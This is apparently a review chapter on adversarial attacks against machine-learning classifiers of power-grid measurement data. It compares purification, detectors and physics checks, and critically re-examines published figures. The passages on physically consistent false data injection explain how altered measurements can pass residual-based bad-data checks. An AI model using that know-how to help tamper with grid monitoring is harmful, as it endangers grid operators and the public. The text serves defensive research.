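Event-participation decomposition began as a way to fill gaps in PMU data. A 2022 project summary from NREL, a US government energy laboratory, lists it under data quality improvement for a national PMU dataset in which only 66% to 70% of the data is good. The method splits a window of data into factors, one of which describes how the PMUs take part in the event, and then rebuilds the window from them. As a defence, it relies on small perturbations barely affecting that factor, so that the event remains in the rebuilt window after the perturbations are removed.

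### Diffusion purification step by step

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* introduced DiffPure, which defends image classifiers by adding a small amount of noise to an input and then removing it with a diffusion model. Cheng and colleagues adapted the idea to PMU data.

They first train a neural network called the noise estimator. The trainer takes a recorded window x, mixes it with random noise ε, and trains the network to predict ε from the mixture. The amount of noise depends on a step number t:

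x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Each value in ε comes from a standard normal distribution. ᾱ_t is the product of (1 − β) over the first t steps, where β is a small number that sets how much noise each step adds. The network learns by minimising ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖, the distance between the true noise and its prediction. This training needs no adversarial examples, so the defence is not tied to a particular attack.

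A diffusion model that generates new data starts with pure noise and removes it step by step. Purification has to preserve the event, so it adds noise to the input only up to an early step T*, called the truncated step, and then denoises from that step. Cheng and colleagues compared 108 combinations of settings on validation data and chose T = 20 steps in total, a truncated step of T* = 4, and S = 3 denoising steps.

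In their schedule, β rises linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. If that range covers the 20 steps, the first four values are 0.0001, 0.0011, 0.0022 and 0.0032, which gives ᾱ₄ = 0.9933. The purifier then multiplies every measurement by 0.9967 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.082. In the group's 2022 attack study, the norm of 242.98 is the square root of 59,040, the number of values in the window, so they appear to scale each window to a root mean square of 1. On that scale, the added noise is about 8% of a typical value, compared with 5% for the FGSM perturbation.

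To remove the noise, the purifier repeats two calculations. It uses the estimator's prediction ε̂ to estimate the clean window, then puts back a smaller amount of the predicted noise, so that the next prediction can correct the first:

x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂) / √ᾱ_t

x_s = x̂ + √(1 − ᾱ_s) · ε̂

Here s is the next, earlier step. In the last round s is 0 and ᾱ₀ is 1, so the purifier adds no noise back and x̂ is the purified window. Three equal steps from 4 to 0 would pass through 2.67 and 1.33, which presumably become 3 and 1. The noise level would then fall from 0.082 to 0.059, then 0.010, then zero. Cheng and colleagues say that skipping intermediate steps in this way saves a lot of time. At their chosen settings it saves only one of four runs of the network, and most of the saving comes from stopping at step 4.

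#### Why denoising can remove an attack

The purifier removes an attack only if the estimator's noise prediction includes the attacker's change as well as the noise the purifier added. Suppose the true value of a measurement is 1.00, the attacker raises it to 1.05, and the purifier's random draw is ε = 0.70. The noisy value is 0.9967 × 1.05 + 0.082 × 0.70, or about 1.104. If the estimator predicts 0.70, the purifier returns 1.05, which still contains the attack. The estimator would have to predict about 1.31 for the purifier to return 1.00.

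It is reasonable to expect this for an attack such as FGSM, because its pattern of increases and decreases of 0.05 looks much like extra random noise, raising the total noise level from about 0.082 to 0.096. The estimator has learned what grid data normally looks like, so the noise it predicts should include most of what does not fit. A smooth perturbation that resembled a real grid disturbance would be harder to remove. Diffusion purification therefore relies on an assumption about what perturbations look like, as the four filters do, but its assumption is broader than any of theirs.

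The choice of T* limits how well the method can work. *ADBM*, by Li, Sun and colleagues, describes a trade-off in diffusion purification between removing adversarial noise effectively and recovering the data accurately. Adding too much noise can make the denoiser return realistic data of the wrong class, which *NADD* calls "purification error". On a grid, the added noise could hide a weak oscillation, and the purifier could return a plausible window of normal operation.

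Cheng and colleagues' search selected a low noise level, the third lowest of the 36 they tried if the schedule stretches to fit each total number of steps. They do not state whether the validation windows contained attacks or, if so, which ones. If they tuned the settings on the same attacks they later tested, a larger or smoother perturbation might need different settings.

### Results on real PMU data

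The 2,468 labelled windows from 41 western PMUs are well balanced, with 594 windows of normal operation, 624 voltage events, 666 frequency events and 584 oscillations. Cheng and colleagues used 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The classifier was the full ResNet-50 design from their 2022 study.

They attacked the classifier with five algorithms. FGSM changed each value by 0.05. BIM and PGD took 100 steps of 0.005, with a maximum change of 0.05, and C&W ran for 50 iterations with a learning rate of 0.01. DeepFool needed no settings. They computed the attacks against the classifier alone, then passed the altered windows through each purifier, so these are static attacks. The table gives the classifier's F1 score in each case.

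| Attack | No purification | Feature squeezing | Low-pass filter | Truncated SVD | Event-participation decomposition | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 95.1% | 96.4% | 95.0% | 96.7% | 96.1% |
| FGSM | 51.3% | 60.5% | 64.9% | 82.6% | 63.2% | 92.7% |
| PGD | 38.1% | 57.4% | 60.4% | 83.8% | 58.0% | 92.8% |
| BIM | 42.2% | 86.8% | 92.7% | 92.8% | 94.4% | 94.9% |
| DeepFool | 51.2% | 89.1% | 94.1% | 92.9% | 96.2% | 95.0% |
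| C&W | 8.5% | 41.7% | 42.4% | 80.1% | 38.2% | 91.4% |

Diffusion purification kept the F1 score above 91% under every attack. Its advantage was clearest under C&W, where it raised the score from 8.5% to 91.4%. SVD, the best of the older filters, raised it to 80.1%, and the other three left it below 43%.

The choice of method mattered much less against weaker attacks. Event-participation decomposition did slightly better than diffusion under DeepFool and almost as well under BIM. Testing only those two attacks would have given no reason to prefer diffusion and would not have shown how badly three of the filters do under C&W.

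On untouched data, diffusion lowered the F1 score from 96.7% to 96.1%, and SVD lowered it to 95.0%. The test set has about 494 windows, so each window accounts for roughly 0.2 points, and the drops amount to about three windows for diffusion and eight for SVD. Differences of half a point between methods could easily be due to chance. Cheng and colleagues report one score for each combination, although the added noise is random and a second run would give slightly different results.

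### Are attacks that stop at the boundary easy to undo?

A smallest-change attack stops just after the label flips, so almost any processing seems likely to push the window back across the boundary. FGSM uses its whole budget on every window, including those that needed far less, and can end up well past the boundary. The low-pass results partly fit this explanation, since the filter restored windows attacked with DeepFool to 94.1% but those attacked with FGSM only to 64.9%.

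C&W also looks for a small change, but the low-pass filter restored C&W windows to only 42.4%. The same contrast appears with feature squeezing and event-participation decomposition. If the C&W examples were in fact close to the boundary, closeness can't be the only thing that makes an attack easy to undo.

DeepFool does not limit the size of its perturbations, so it should eventually fool the classifier on nearly every window. It succeeded on 100% of windows when Cheng and colleagues ran it on a ResNet-50 in their 2025 study of transferred attacks. In the 2023 study, however, the undefended classifier still scored 51.2% under DeepFool, so the attack probably failed on many windows, and those needed no repair. This complicates the comparison with C&W, but the low-pass filter still recovered a larger share of the points lost to DeepFool, about 43 of 45, than of those lost to C&W, 34 of 88.

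One possible explanation is that 50 iterations were too few for C&W to minimise its perturbations. C&W also has an optional setting that makes it continue past the boundary until the wrong label has a clear lead, and Cheng and colleagues do not report its value. The 2025 study provides some indirect evidence against this explanation, although its attack settings may have differed from theirs. Perturbations that go well past one network's boundary should fool other networks more often, but C&W examples transferred less often than DeepFool examples in all 20 pairs of different networks. From ResNet-50 to VGG-13, for instance, the rates were 10.8% for C&W and 19.5% for DeepFool.

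The kind of perturbation may matter more than its size. SVD did almost as well as the low-pass filter under DeepFool, but nearly 38 points better under C&W. Possibly much of the C&W perturbation lay below 10 Hz but was poorly coordinated across the PMUs, so that it passed through the low-pass filter but was removed by SVD. The 2023 paper doesn't include a plot of the perturbations by frequency or a table of their sizes, either of which would test this.

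BIM and PGD had the same settings and differed mainly in their starting point, yet the low-pass filter restored BIM windows to 92.7% and PGD windows to only 60.4%. Perhaps the BIM code stopped once the label changed, while PGD's random start left it with a larger perturbation. Whatever the cause, readers cannot judge how hard a test was from the attack's name alone.

#### Perturbations shaped to look normal

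An attacker can also choose perturbations that filters are less likely to remove. In the 2025 study, Cheng and colleagues limited how noisy an attacked window could look. They passed the window through median filters, which replace each value with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and counted what the filters removed as noise. The attack could change the signal-to-noise ratio by at most 1 decibel, which is less than the ratio's standard deviation of 1.6 decibels in a sample of ordinary data from 40 PMUs. The noise before and after the attack also had to show no clear difference in a statistical test.

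A limit of one decibel allows the measured noise to grow by only about 12%. Any larger part of the perturbation has to be smooth enough to pass through the median filters, and it would probably pass through other smoothing filters too. Even under these limits and without access to the classifiers' gradients, the group's best attack fooled four classifiers on 36% to 65% of windows, within 1,000 queries per window. The L2 limit of 40 was generous, at more than three times the norm of the FGSM perturbation in the 2023 study. The researchers did not run these attacks against any purifier. Doing so would be a useful test of whether diffusion still works when the perturbation looks less like noise.

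### Processing time

A PMU that reports 30 times a second leaves about 33 milliseconds between reports. Cheng and colleagues measured the average time each method took to process a new set of measurements. They ran diffusion on a graphics processor and divided the work of the other methods among parallel threads.

| Purification | 40 PMUs | 80 PMUs | 120 PMUs | 160 PMUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 1 ms | 2 ms | 3 ms | 4 ms |
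| Low-pass filter | <1 ms | 1 ms | 2 ms | 3 ms |
| Truncated SVD | 12 ms | 27 ms | 45 ms | 76 ms |
| Event-participation decomposition | 37 ms | 85 ms | 130 ms | 178 ms |
| Diffusion | 18 ms | 24 ms | 29 ms | 34 ms |

Diffusion is slower than SVD for 40 PMUs but faster from 80 upwards, because the graphics processor handles the extra values in parallel. At 160 PMUs it takes 34 milliseconds, just over the time available, so it would fall slightly behind on a network the size of the group's eastern dataset, which has 179 PMUs. This matters only if the operator wants a new label after every report, since a system that classified one window a second would have plenty of time.

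### The two distance theorems

Cheng and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation of why diffusion purification works. They pass an original window x and its attacked version x′ through the purifier with the same random noise, and track the L2 distance between them. They state in two theorems that this distance decreases, first while the purifier adds noise and then while it removes the noise.

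The first theorem is correct but says very little. Both windows receive the same noise, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

‖x_T* − x′_T*‖ = √ᾱ_T* · ‖x − x′‖

With the chosen settings, the factor is 0.9967, so the perturbation shrinks by about 0.3%. An FGSM perturbation with a norm of 12.15 would still have a norm of 12.11. This reduction does not help, because the forward step shrinks the event by the same factor and the first denoising step then divides by that factor. Multiplying all measurements by one half would also halve the perturbation's norm, without making the event easier to recognise.

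The second theorem covers the denoising steps, where the real work happens, and it rests on an assumption about the noise estimator. Let Δ be the difference between the two noisy windows at step t. The proof requires that

ε_θ(x_t + Δ, t) − ε_θ(x_t, t) = Δ / √(1 − ᾱ_t) + γ, with ‖γ‖ ≤ C_t‖Δ‖

The first term on the right is how much the noise prediction would have to rise to include the whole perturbation. In the one-value example above, it is the rise from 0.70 to 1.31. The second term, γ, is the shortfall or excess of the actual rise, and C_t is a constant that depends on the noise schedule. At step 4, the stated condition requires the actual rise to match the ideal one to within about 8%. The theorem therefore assumes that the estimator already identifies nearly all of the perturbation as noise, which a proof of the defence would need to establish.

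The condition is stricter than necessary because the proof drops a factor of √(1 − ᾱ_t). Restoring that factor would raise the permitted mismatch at step 4 from 8% to about 99%. An estimator that hardly responded to the attack would then satisfy the condition, and the theorem would still hold, since its inequality guarantees only that the distance does not grow.

The theorem's condition also concerns only the size of the estimator's error, but the proof requires the error itself to stay nearly the same. Errors of equal size can point in different directions, so the condition does not guarantee this. The theorem assumes that the perturbation's L2 norm is at most ξ, which is 0.05 in the experiments, but the FGSM perturbations had a norm of about 12.

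Cheng and colleagues do not check whether their estimator meets the condition, but they plot the average distance between the original and attacked data during purification. The distance falls in both stages, mostly at the start of denoising. The plot is more informative than the theorem, but it shows an average over the attacks they ran.

#### Distance and the correct label

Even a large reduction in distance does not guarantee the correct label, because the purified window may still fall on the wrong side of a nearby decision boundary. In the 2022 study, a perturbation with a norm of only 0.53 made the classifier mislabel a window of normal operation. If purification removed 90% of an FGSM perturbation with a norm of 12, the remainder would have a norm of 1.2, more than twice as large, and could still change the label, depending on its direction.

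The theorems also compare the purified attacked window with the purified clean window, not with the original. If the purifier removes a weak oscillation from both, they can be almost identical yet both misrepresent the original. For image classifiers, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mapped how purifiers respond to small changes around an input and found that they rarely reverse a perturbation and more often smooth it into a consistent direction. It also found that diffusion purifiers alter clean images more than simple filters, which leave them almost unchanged.

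A proof that the label is correct would have to link the remaining perturbation to the distance from the classifier's decision boundary. Neither theorem does this, and diffusion purification in this form has no certified radius. Randomized smoothing, which also adds noise, can provide one because it combines the classifier's outputs on many noisy copies of the input.

### Later work on purification

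The 2023 paper is a preprint. The reference list of *INTARG* (2026), a paper about attacks on electricity demand forecasts, includes a version with the same title and authors, published in *IEEE Transactions on Power Systems* in 2025. The figures in that version may differ from the preprint's. In their 2025 paper on transferred attacks, Cheng and colleagues still list more robust defences as future work. *Super-efficient detector and defense method for adversarial attacks in power quality classification* (2024) notes that there are also few studies of defences for power quality classifiers.

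Most recent work on diffusion purification has been on images, and some of it would be worth trying on grid data. *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (Pei et al., 2025) presents a method that, at every denoising step, copies the low-frequency part of the attacked image's amplitude spectrum into the purified image and keeps the purified image's low-frequency phase close to the attacked image's. This preserves more of the original content if the attack has mostly left the low frequencies unchanged. The 10 Hz filter relied on a similar assumption and did poorly against C&W on PMU data, so this method could leave part of such an attack in the purified window.

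LoRID, a method from Los Alamos National Laboratory, may suit PMU data better. It combines repeated diffusion with tensor decomposition, which extends the idea behind SVD to data with more than two dimensions. Diffusion and SVD were the two best defences against C&W in the Riverside experiment, and a PMU window has three dimensions (time, sensor and channel). The laboratory reports very high accuracy under attack on benchmark datasets. *FlowPure* (2025) notes that later tests have often shown that earlier ones overestimated the robustness of diffusion purification on images, so such results need some caution.

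## Anomaly detectors and physics checks

An anomaly detector checks each window of measurements and rejects any that look tampered with, so the classifier never labels them. Windows that pass are unchanged, so they keep the weak oscillations that a purifier, which alters every window, might smooth away. However, the detector will sometimes reject a genuine record.

### What a rejected record costs

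A detector's detection rate is the share of attacked windows that it rejects, and its false rejection rate is the share of untouched windows that it rejects. Most detectors compute a score and reject windows on one side of a threshold, so a stricter threshold raises both rates. A detection rate means little without the false rejection rate, because a detector that rejected every window would have a detection rate of 100%.

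Even a low false rejection rate matters, because attacks are rare. Suppose an attacker alters one record in 1,000, and the detector rejects 99% of altered records and 1% of genuine ones. Out of 100,000 records, it rejects 99 of the 100 altered ones and 999 of the 99,900 genuine ones, so about 91% of its rejections are mistakes.

Rejecting a window of normal operation does little harm, because another follows immediately. A fault may last a fraction of a second and leave only one record. Protective relays will usually have disconnected the line already, but the operator still needs the type and location of the fault to send a repair crew to the right place. Genuine faults are also the records most at risk of rejection, because they are themselves anomalies. A detector trained only on normal operation would probably reject most of them.

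If a system discards suspicious data, an attacker can hide a fault without fooling the classifier, because any perturbation crude enough to trigger the detector will do. A system that kept the classifier's label and attached a warning would avoid this problem, though the operator would then have to decide how far to trust the label.

### The 13-node benchmark

The best-known test of a detector on grid faults uses simulated data from a small, standard test network with 13 nodes. Ardito, Deldjoo and colleagues had earlier used this distribution network in *Machine-learned Adversarial Attacks against Fault Prediction Systems in Smart Electrical Grids* (2022) to measure how badly attacks damage fault classifiers. They divided it into four zones and simulated 11 kinds of short circuit in each, such as one phase to ground or all three phases together, with 22 fault resistances. They measured the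 voltages at four places for each of the resulting 968 faults, which gave them 3,872 samples.

The classifier was a plain neural network with two hidden layers. It predicted the fault's zone, its type, or both at once. The table gives its accuracy without an attack and under three white-box attacks with a budget of 0.04. In these attacks, the attacker accepts any wrong label.

| Task | Possible labels | No attack | FGSM | BIM | C&W |
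|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault zone | 4 | 71.3% | 16.6% | 16.0% | 28.1% |
| Fault type | 11 | 45.7% | 9% | 5% | 16% |
| Zone and type together | 44 | 45.4% | 10% | 3% | 14% |

The attacked accuracies in the last row are calculated from the paper's percentage losses. Ardito and colleagues divide each loss by the accuracy that remains after the attack, so they report the fall from 45.4% to 3% as a "degradation" of 1,408%. They conclude that attacks grow stronger as the task becomes more complex. Measured as a share of the original accuracy, the losses clearly follow this pattern for BIM (78%, 88% and 93% on the three tasks) but not clearly for FGSM (77%, 80% and 77%).

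They also tried attacks that steer the classifier towards a particular wrong label, for instance to send a repair crew to zone 3 when the fault is in zone 2. These did less damage, leaving zone accuracy at 63% under C&W and about 27% under FGSM and BIM. The accuracy scores don't show how often the classifier chose the zone the attacker wanted.

The inputs to this classifier are statistical features of the voltage signals, such as their energy and skewness, and the attacks appear to change those features directly. An attacker on the communication network can change only the voltages, so they would have to find a waveform that produces the altered features, and for some combinations of features none may exist. A real attacker may therefore be unable to reduce the classifier's accuracy as far as the table shows.

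### FaultGuard

Ardito and colleagues tested no defence. *FaultGuard* (Efatinasab, Marchiori and colleagues, 2024) tests two, an anomaly detector and adversarial training, using the public dataset released with *IEEE13-AdvAttack* (Ardito, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2022), which comes from the same 13-node network. The system discards any window of incoming data that the detector rejects and passes the rest to a classifier trained on adversarial examples. Fault type and fault zone have separate classifiers.

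#### The classifier and its adversarial training

The classifier is a single-layer gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that processes a sequence step by step while retaining information from earlier steps. It reads each window both forwards and backwards. Without attacks or defences, it identified the zone in 95.8% of test windows (the paper's headline accuracy of 0.958) and the type in 60.4%. The best conventional model in the comparison, the tree-based XGBoost, reached 84.1% for zone and 56.0% for type.

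For adversarial training, Efatinasab and colleagues computed new FGSM and BIM examples for every batch, with a budget of 0.2. Ozdagli and colleagues had suggested this iterative method but not tried it. It raised training time from just over a minute to 79 minutes for the type classifier and 95 minutes for the zone classifier. The next table gives test accuracy at a budget of 0.05. RFGSM is a version of FGSM that adds random noise.

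| Classifier | No attack | FGSM | BIM | C&W | RFGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault type, ordinary training | 60.4% | 18.0% | 20.8% | 13.8% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Fault type, adversarial training | 61.8% | 50.0% | 47.9% | 45.8% | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Fault zone, ordinary training | 95.8% | 45.1% | 70.1% | 42.3% | 38.1% | 38.1% |
| Fault zone, adversarial training | 96.5% | 94.4% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 93.0% | 93.0% |

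In tests by Efatinasab and colleagues, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 25 to 55 percentage points. This is far more than Ozdagli and colleagues gained against fresh attacks, but Efatinasab and colleagues do not say whether their attacks were fresh or replayed.

Some of the attacks also look weak. BIM should normally do at least as much damage as FGSM, yet the ordinary zone classifier kept 70.1% accuracy under BIM and only 45.1% under FGSM. C&W normally fools an undefended network on almost every input, but the zone classifier labelled 42.3% of windows correctly under it. RFGSM and PGD have identical scores in three of the four rows, so they may have been nearly the same attack.

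The budget of 0.05 is only a quarter of the one used in training. Efatinasab and colleagues also tested budgets up to 0.5 and plotted the results, but their table of accuracies covers only the smallest budget.

The test set was small. If the paper cut its accuracies off after three decimals, every one in the table corresponds to a whole number of windows out of 144. The small gains on untouched data would then amount to two windows for fault type and one for fault zone. Neighbouring windows in the dataset share half their data, so a random split into training and test sets would leave many test windows overlapping with training windows and inflate all the accuracies. Efatinasab and colleagues do not explain how they split the windows.

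#### The detector

The detector comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into artificial grid data, and the discriminator learns to tell it from real data. After training, Efatinasab and colleagues discard the generator and use the discriminator as the detector, which accepts or rejects each input using a threshold of 0.5.

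A discriminator trained this way learns to recognise the generator's mistakes, which need not resemble an attacker's changes. The researchers therefore also computed FGSM and BIM examples against the fault classifier in each round of training, and trained the discriminator to reject them. The table shows its accuracy with and without this step, averaged over budgets from 0.05 to 0.5.

| Detector | FGSM | BIM | C&W | RFGSM | PGD |
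|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault type, GAN only | 67.4% | 26.1% | 38.6% | 70.3% | 70.0% |
| Fault type, with adversarial examples | 100% | 100% | 89.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Fault zone, GAN only | 27.4% | 24.1% | 23.2% | 30.0% | 29.3% |
| Fault zone, with adversarial examples | 100% | 99.9% | 10.8% | 100% | 100% |

The discriminator did poorly by itself and almost perfectly after extra training on FGSM and BIM examples, except against C&W. Efatinasab and colleagues suggest that this training carries over to other attacks. The evidence is limited, because RFGSM and PGD are close relatives of FGSM and BIM and also follow the sign of the gradient. C&W works differently, and on the zone task the extra training lowered the discriminator's accuracy against it from 23.2% to 10.8%. Adding C&W examples to the training did not improve on the original discriminator.

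This is plausible if C&W perturbations are much smaller than the others. A detector that has learned to reject large, regular steps up and down may treat a window with a slight, irregular change as genuine. In the zone experiment, the retrained classifier protected against C&W better than the detector did, since it still labelled 95.1% of the C&W windows correctly.

#### The missing false rejection rate

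Efatinasab and colleagues do not report how often the detector rejects untouched windows. They describe testing it on a mixture of attacked and untouched data, so its scores would normally include these errors. But the scores imply that very little of the mixture was untouched. The trained zone detector scored 100% under FGSM, so it must have accepted every untouched window in that test. If the C&W test contained the same untouched windows, the detector would have accepted them again, and its score would have been at least their share of the data. It scored 10.8%, so at least 89% of the data must have been attacked. The percentages in the table are therefore close to the share of attacked windows that the detector caught.

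Another test gives a rough upper limit on the share of real windows the detector rejects. On a mixture of real windows and artificial ones from the generator, its accuracy was 99.1% for fault type and 97.2% for fault zone. If half of the windows were real, it rejected at most 1.8% of the real ones for fault type and 5.6% for fault zone. The researchers generated about 1,500 artificial samples for a related experiment. If they mixed that many with 144 real windows, the limits rise to about 10% and 32%, which would be too high for practical use.

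The paper does give "false alarm" probabilities of 13.7% and 0.2%, but these concern the classifier. To reduce errors, Efatinasab and colleagues propose waiting for two consecutive faulty windows before notifying the operator, and calculate the accuracy of the result as

1 − (1 − accuracy)²

This gives 84.3% for fault type and 99.8% for fault zone. The first figure leaves an error of 15.7%, so the 13.7% is probably a slip. More importantly, an operator cannot use the formula to decide which of two conflicting labels to believe. It gives only the chance that at least one of two independent labels is correct, and the labels are not independent when the windows overlap.

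#### The detector and the classifier together

All the white-box attacks in the study targeted the classifier alone, although the detector is also a neural network and a white-box attacker could use the gradients of both to attack them together. The 100% detection rates therefore apply to an attacker who does not know about the detector or ignores it.

Efatinasab and colleagues also score the detector and the classifier separately, which obscures how many correct labels the combined system loses. At a budget of 0.05, the retrained zone classifier labels 94.4% of FGSM windows correctly. But the detector rejects all FGSM windows at every budget and the system discards them, so the operator receives no label for any of these faults. The case for using the detector therefore depends on larger perturbations that the classifier can't handle.

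The study also includes a gray-box attacker, who has access to grid data but not to the models. He trains his own GAN and feeds its artificial data to the classifier. Efatinasab and colleagues report success rates of 81.8% for fault type and 75.0% for fault zone, which are the shares of possible labels that the classifier gave to the artificial data at least once (9 of 11 types and 3 of 4 zones). Since the classifier must label every input, these rates do not measure how often the attacker could produce the false fault he wanted.

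### A detector for power quality signals

*Super-efficient detector and defense method for adversarial attacks in power quality classification* applies the same idea to voltage and current waveforms, and claims to be the first work on detecting attacks on power quality classifiers. The operator places its detector, a convolutional network that classifies inputs as attacked or genuine, in front of an existing classifier. The paper tests the detector against FGSM and a variant of it, PGD, and SSA, which is probably the signal-specific attack of Tian and colleagues.

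According to the abstract, the detector has "an extremely high recognition rate" for all four attacks and needs no adjustment for different environments. The abstract gives no figures and does not mention how often the detector rejects genuine signals. That rate matters particularly here because some genuine disturbances, such as transients (short bursts of high-frequency oscillation on top of the normal waveform), are hard to tell from tampering.

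If SSA is Tian and colleagues' attack, which needed only tiny changes to the signal, including it would make this a more demanding test than FaultGuard's. The result may not hold for new attacks if the detector was trained on examples of the same four. The abstract does not state whether it was, and does not mention an attack computed against the detector.

### Physics residuals

A detector can also use the physical laws that connect measurements at different points of the grid. Voltages, currents and power flows have to satisfy the network equations, and a change that violates those equations leaves a mismatch, called a residual. The method requires more measurements than are needed to describe the state of the grid, so that some can be used to check the others.

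Consider two buses joined by a single line. Engineers usually scale grid quantities so that the normal voltage is 1. On that scale, suppose the line has a reactance (its opposition to alternating current) of 0.1 and negligible resistance. When both voltages are close to 1, the power flow is approximately the difference between the two voltage angles, in radians, divided by the reactance:

P = (θ₁ − θ₂) / 0.1

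Sensors measure both angles and the flow. The residual is the difference between the measured flow and the flow calculated from the equation. The operator rejects any record whose residual exceeds 0.01.

| Case | θ₁ | θ₂ | Measured flow | Flow from equation | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched data | 0 | −0.050 | 0.502 | 0.500 | 0.002 |
| Attacker changes the flow only | 0 | −0.050 | 0.602 | 0.500 | 0.102 |
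| Attacker changes each value by 0.005, without coordination | −0.005 | −0.045 | 0.507 | 0.400 | 0.107 |
| Attacker changes the flow and one angle together | 0 | −0.060 | 0.602 | 0.600 | 0.002 |

The third case resembles an FGSM perturbation. Each change is tiny, but the residual is more than ten times the limit because dividing by 0.1 multiplies the error in the angles by ten. A physics check could therefore be quite sensitive to ordinary adversarial examples. In the fourth case, the flow is wrong by 0.1, as in the second, but the residual is still 0.002, the same as before the attack, and comes from ordinary measurement error.

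#### Why a consistent perturbation passes

The same thing happens on a network of any size. Let x be the state of the grid (for simplicity, its voltage angles), and let H be the matrix that converts a state into the measurements it should produce. The actual measurements are z = Hx + e, where e is measurement error. Operators estimate the state from the measurements by least squares, x̂ = Kz, where K is a matrix with the property that KH is the identity. In other words, the estimate is exact when there is no error. The residual is

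r = z − Hx̂ = z − HKz

Now the attacker picks a false change c to the state and adds Hc to the measurements. The new residual is

z + Hc − HK(z + Hc) = z − HKz + Hc − HKHc = r

The last two terms cancel because KH is the identity. The altered data describe a state that the grid could be in, so no check based on these equations can expose them. In the full nonlinear alternating-current equations, a function h replaces H, and the attacker adds h(x + c) − h(x) instead. The attacker needs to know the properties of the lines and the grid's present state, and has to control every measurement that the false state affects.

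The check still limits the attacker, who can change the data only in ways that match a change in the grid's state. There are fewer independent changes of this kind than there are measurements. By Goodfellow and colleagues' argument, an attacker with fewer independent values to adjust has to change each of them more. How much this would help an event classifier depends on whether it is sensitive to the changes the attacker can still make.

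#### Testing for bad data

The usual test adds up the squared residuals, each scaled by the expected measurement error, and compares the total with a limit from the chi-squared distribution. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (2026) sets the limit so that untouched data exceed it 5% of the time. Unlike FaultGuard's detector, this test lets the operator choose the false rejection rate in advance, provided that the assumptions about measurement error are correct. A 5% rate would be far too high for testing every PMU report, because at 30 reports a second it would cause one or two false rejections every second.

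The 2026 paper examines whether physically consistent false data can also evade a detector that learns what normal measurements look like. It generates the false data with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input to a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. The number of compressed values equals the number of state variables, so that the autoencoder's output follows the structure of the power system. The paper tests both the chi-squared check and a learned detector that measures how badly it rebuilds the data. The tests use 1,440 simulated measurement sets for each power network.

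Combining a learned detector with a physics check does not remove the problem. *Physics-Informed Convolutional Autoencoder for Cyber Anomaly Detection in Power Distribution Grids* (2023) scores each measurement by adding the error in rebuilding it to a physics mismatch. For voltage, the mismatch is

|V − P/(I cos φ)|² + |V − Q/(I sin φ)|²

where I is the current, P and Q are the active and reactive power, and φ is the angle between voltage and current. Take V = 1, I = 0.5, cos φ = 0.8 and sin φ = 0.6, so that P = 0.4 and Q = 0.3. If an attacker raises the voltage reading to 1.05, each term becomes 0.05², or 0.0025, and the mismatch is 0.005. If he also raises P to 0.42 and Q to 0.315, it returns to zero. Squaring also makes the physics term weak against small changes. Here it adds only a tenth of the size of the change itself.

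Attackers can treat a physics check as a constraint when they compute an attack. The review *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023) describes such an attack, by Liu and Shu, on neural networks that estimate the state of the grid. They maximised the error in the estimate under three conditions: the data had to pass the bad-data check, only a limited number of measurements could change, and each change had to stay within a set range. An attack on an event classifier would need a different objective but could keep the same conditions.

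#### Physics checks and real events

No published study appears to have measured how well a physics check screens inputs to an event classifier. Niazazari and Livani expected a utility's bad-data detector to catch their largest perturbations but did not test this. Their classifier used only voltages, and without currents the data probably would not have supported a check of the network equations.

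A check based on the healthy network could also reject the event records that the classifier is meant to label. The two-bus equation describes a healthy line. If a short circuit occurs halfway along it, current flows to the fault, and the power entering at one end no longer matches the power leaving at the other. The residual becomes large even though every measurement is correct. Opening a line or switching in a capacitor bank also makes the equations inaccurate until the operator's network model is updated.

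The check could allow for a fault at an unknown place with an unknown resistance. But each unknown it estimates makes the equations easier to satisfy, for an attacker's false measurements as well as for those from a genuine fault. A study of such a check would need to report the false rejection rate for each type of event, because an average dominated by normal operation could hide the rejection of nearly every fault.

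A power quality classifier that receives a single waveform from one point offers even less to check, because there is no second measurement to compare with the waveform.

### Physics in the classifier's features

Another approach uses physics to choose what the classifier looks at. After a disturbance, a grid's voltages and frequency swing at a few characteristic rates and gradually settle. Modal decomposition describes each PMU signal as a sum of these swings, called modes:

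x(n) = R₁Z₁ⁿ + R₂Z₂ⁿ + … + noise

Here n counts the samples. Each Z sets how fast a mode oscillates and how quickly it decays, and is the same for every PMU. Each R sets the strength and phase of the mode at one PMU. A mode might swing once every two seconds and lose a quarter of its size each second. One might expect a classifier to be harder to fool if it receives only these values instead of thousands of separate samples.

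Bahwal, Kosut and Sankar (2024), in *An Adversarial Approach to Evaluating the Robustness of Event Identification Models*, tested this idea on simulated data from a synthetic 500-bus grid modelled on South Carolina. Their classifiers distinguish the loss of a generator from the loss of a load. They disconnected 50 generators and 75 loads, one at a time, under different levels of demand, producing 750 events of each kind. Each simulation lasted 11 seconds, and 95 PMUs recorded voltage magnitude, voltage angle and frequency 30 times a second. The features include mode strengths and phases from only the 20 PMUs with the strongest signals.

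They compared logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the features, with gradient boosting, which adds up many one-question decision trees. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model scores a random event of one class above a random event of the other, which is 50% for guessing. On untouched data, gradient boosting had an AUC close to 100%, higher than logistic regression.

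#### An attack through the modes

The attacker in this study controls only some of the PMUs. He moves the features in the direction that favours the wrong class and turns them back into signals for his PMUs. He then extracts the features again from the complete data, because the untouched PMUs also influence the modes. He repeats the process until the classifier gives the wrong label or he reaches a limit on attempts. Unlike the attack on the 13-node features, this one produces signals that an intruder could send.

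For logistic regression, the weights give the direction of the change. Decision trees have no useful gradient, because their output jumps at a threshold and is constant elsewhere. Bahwal and colleagues used the difference between each tree's two outputs as a crude substitute.

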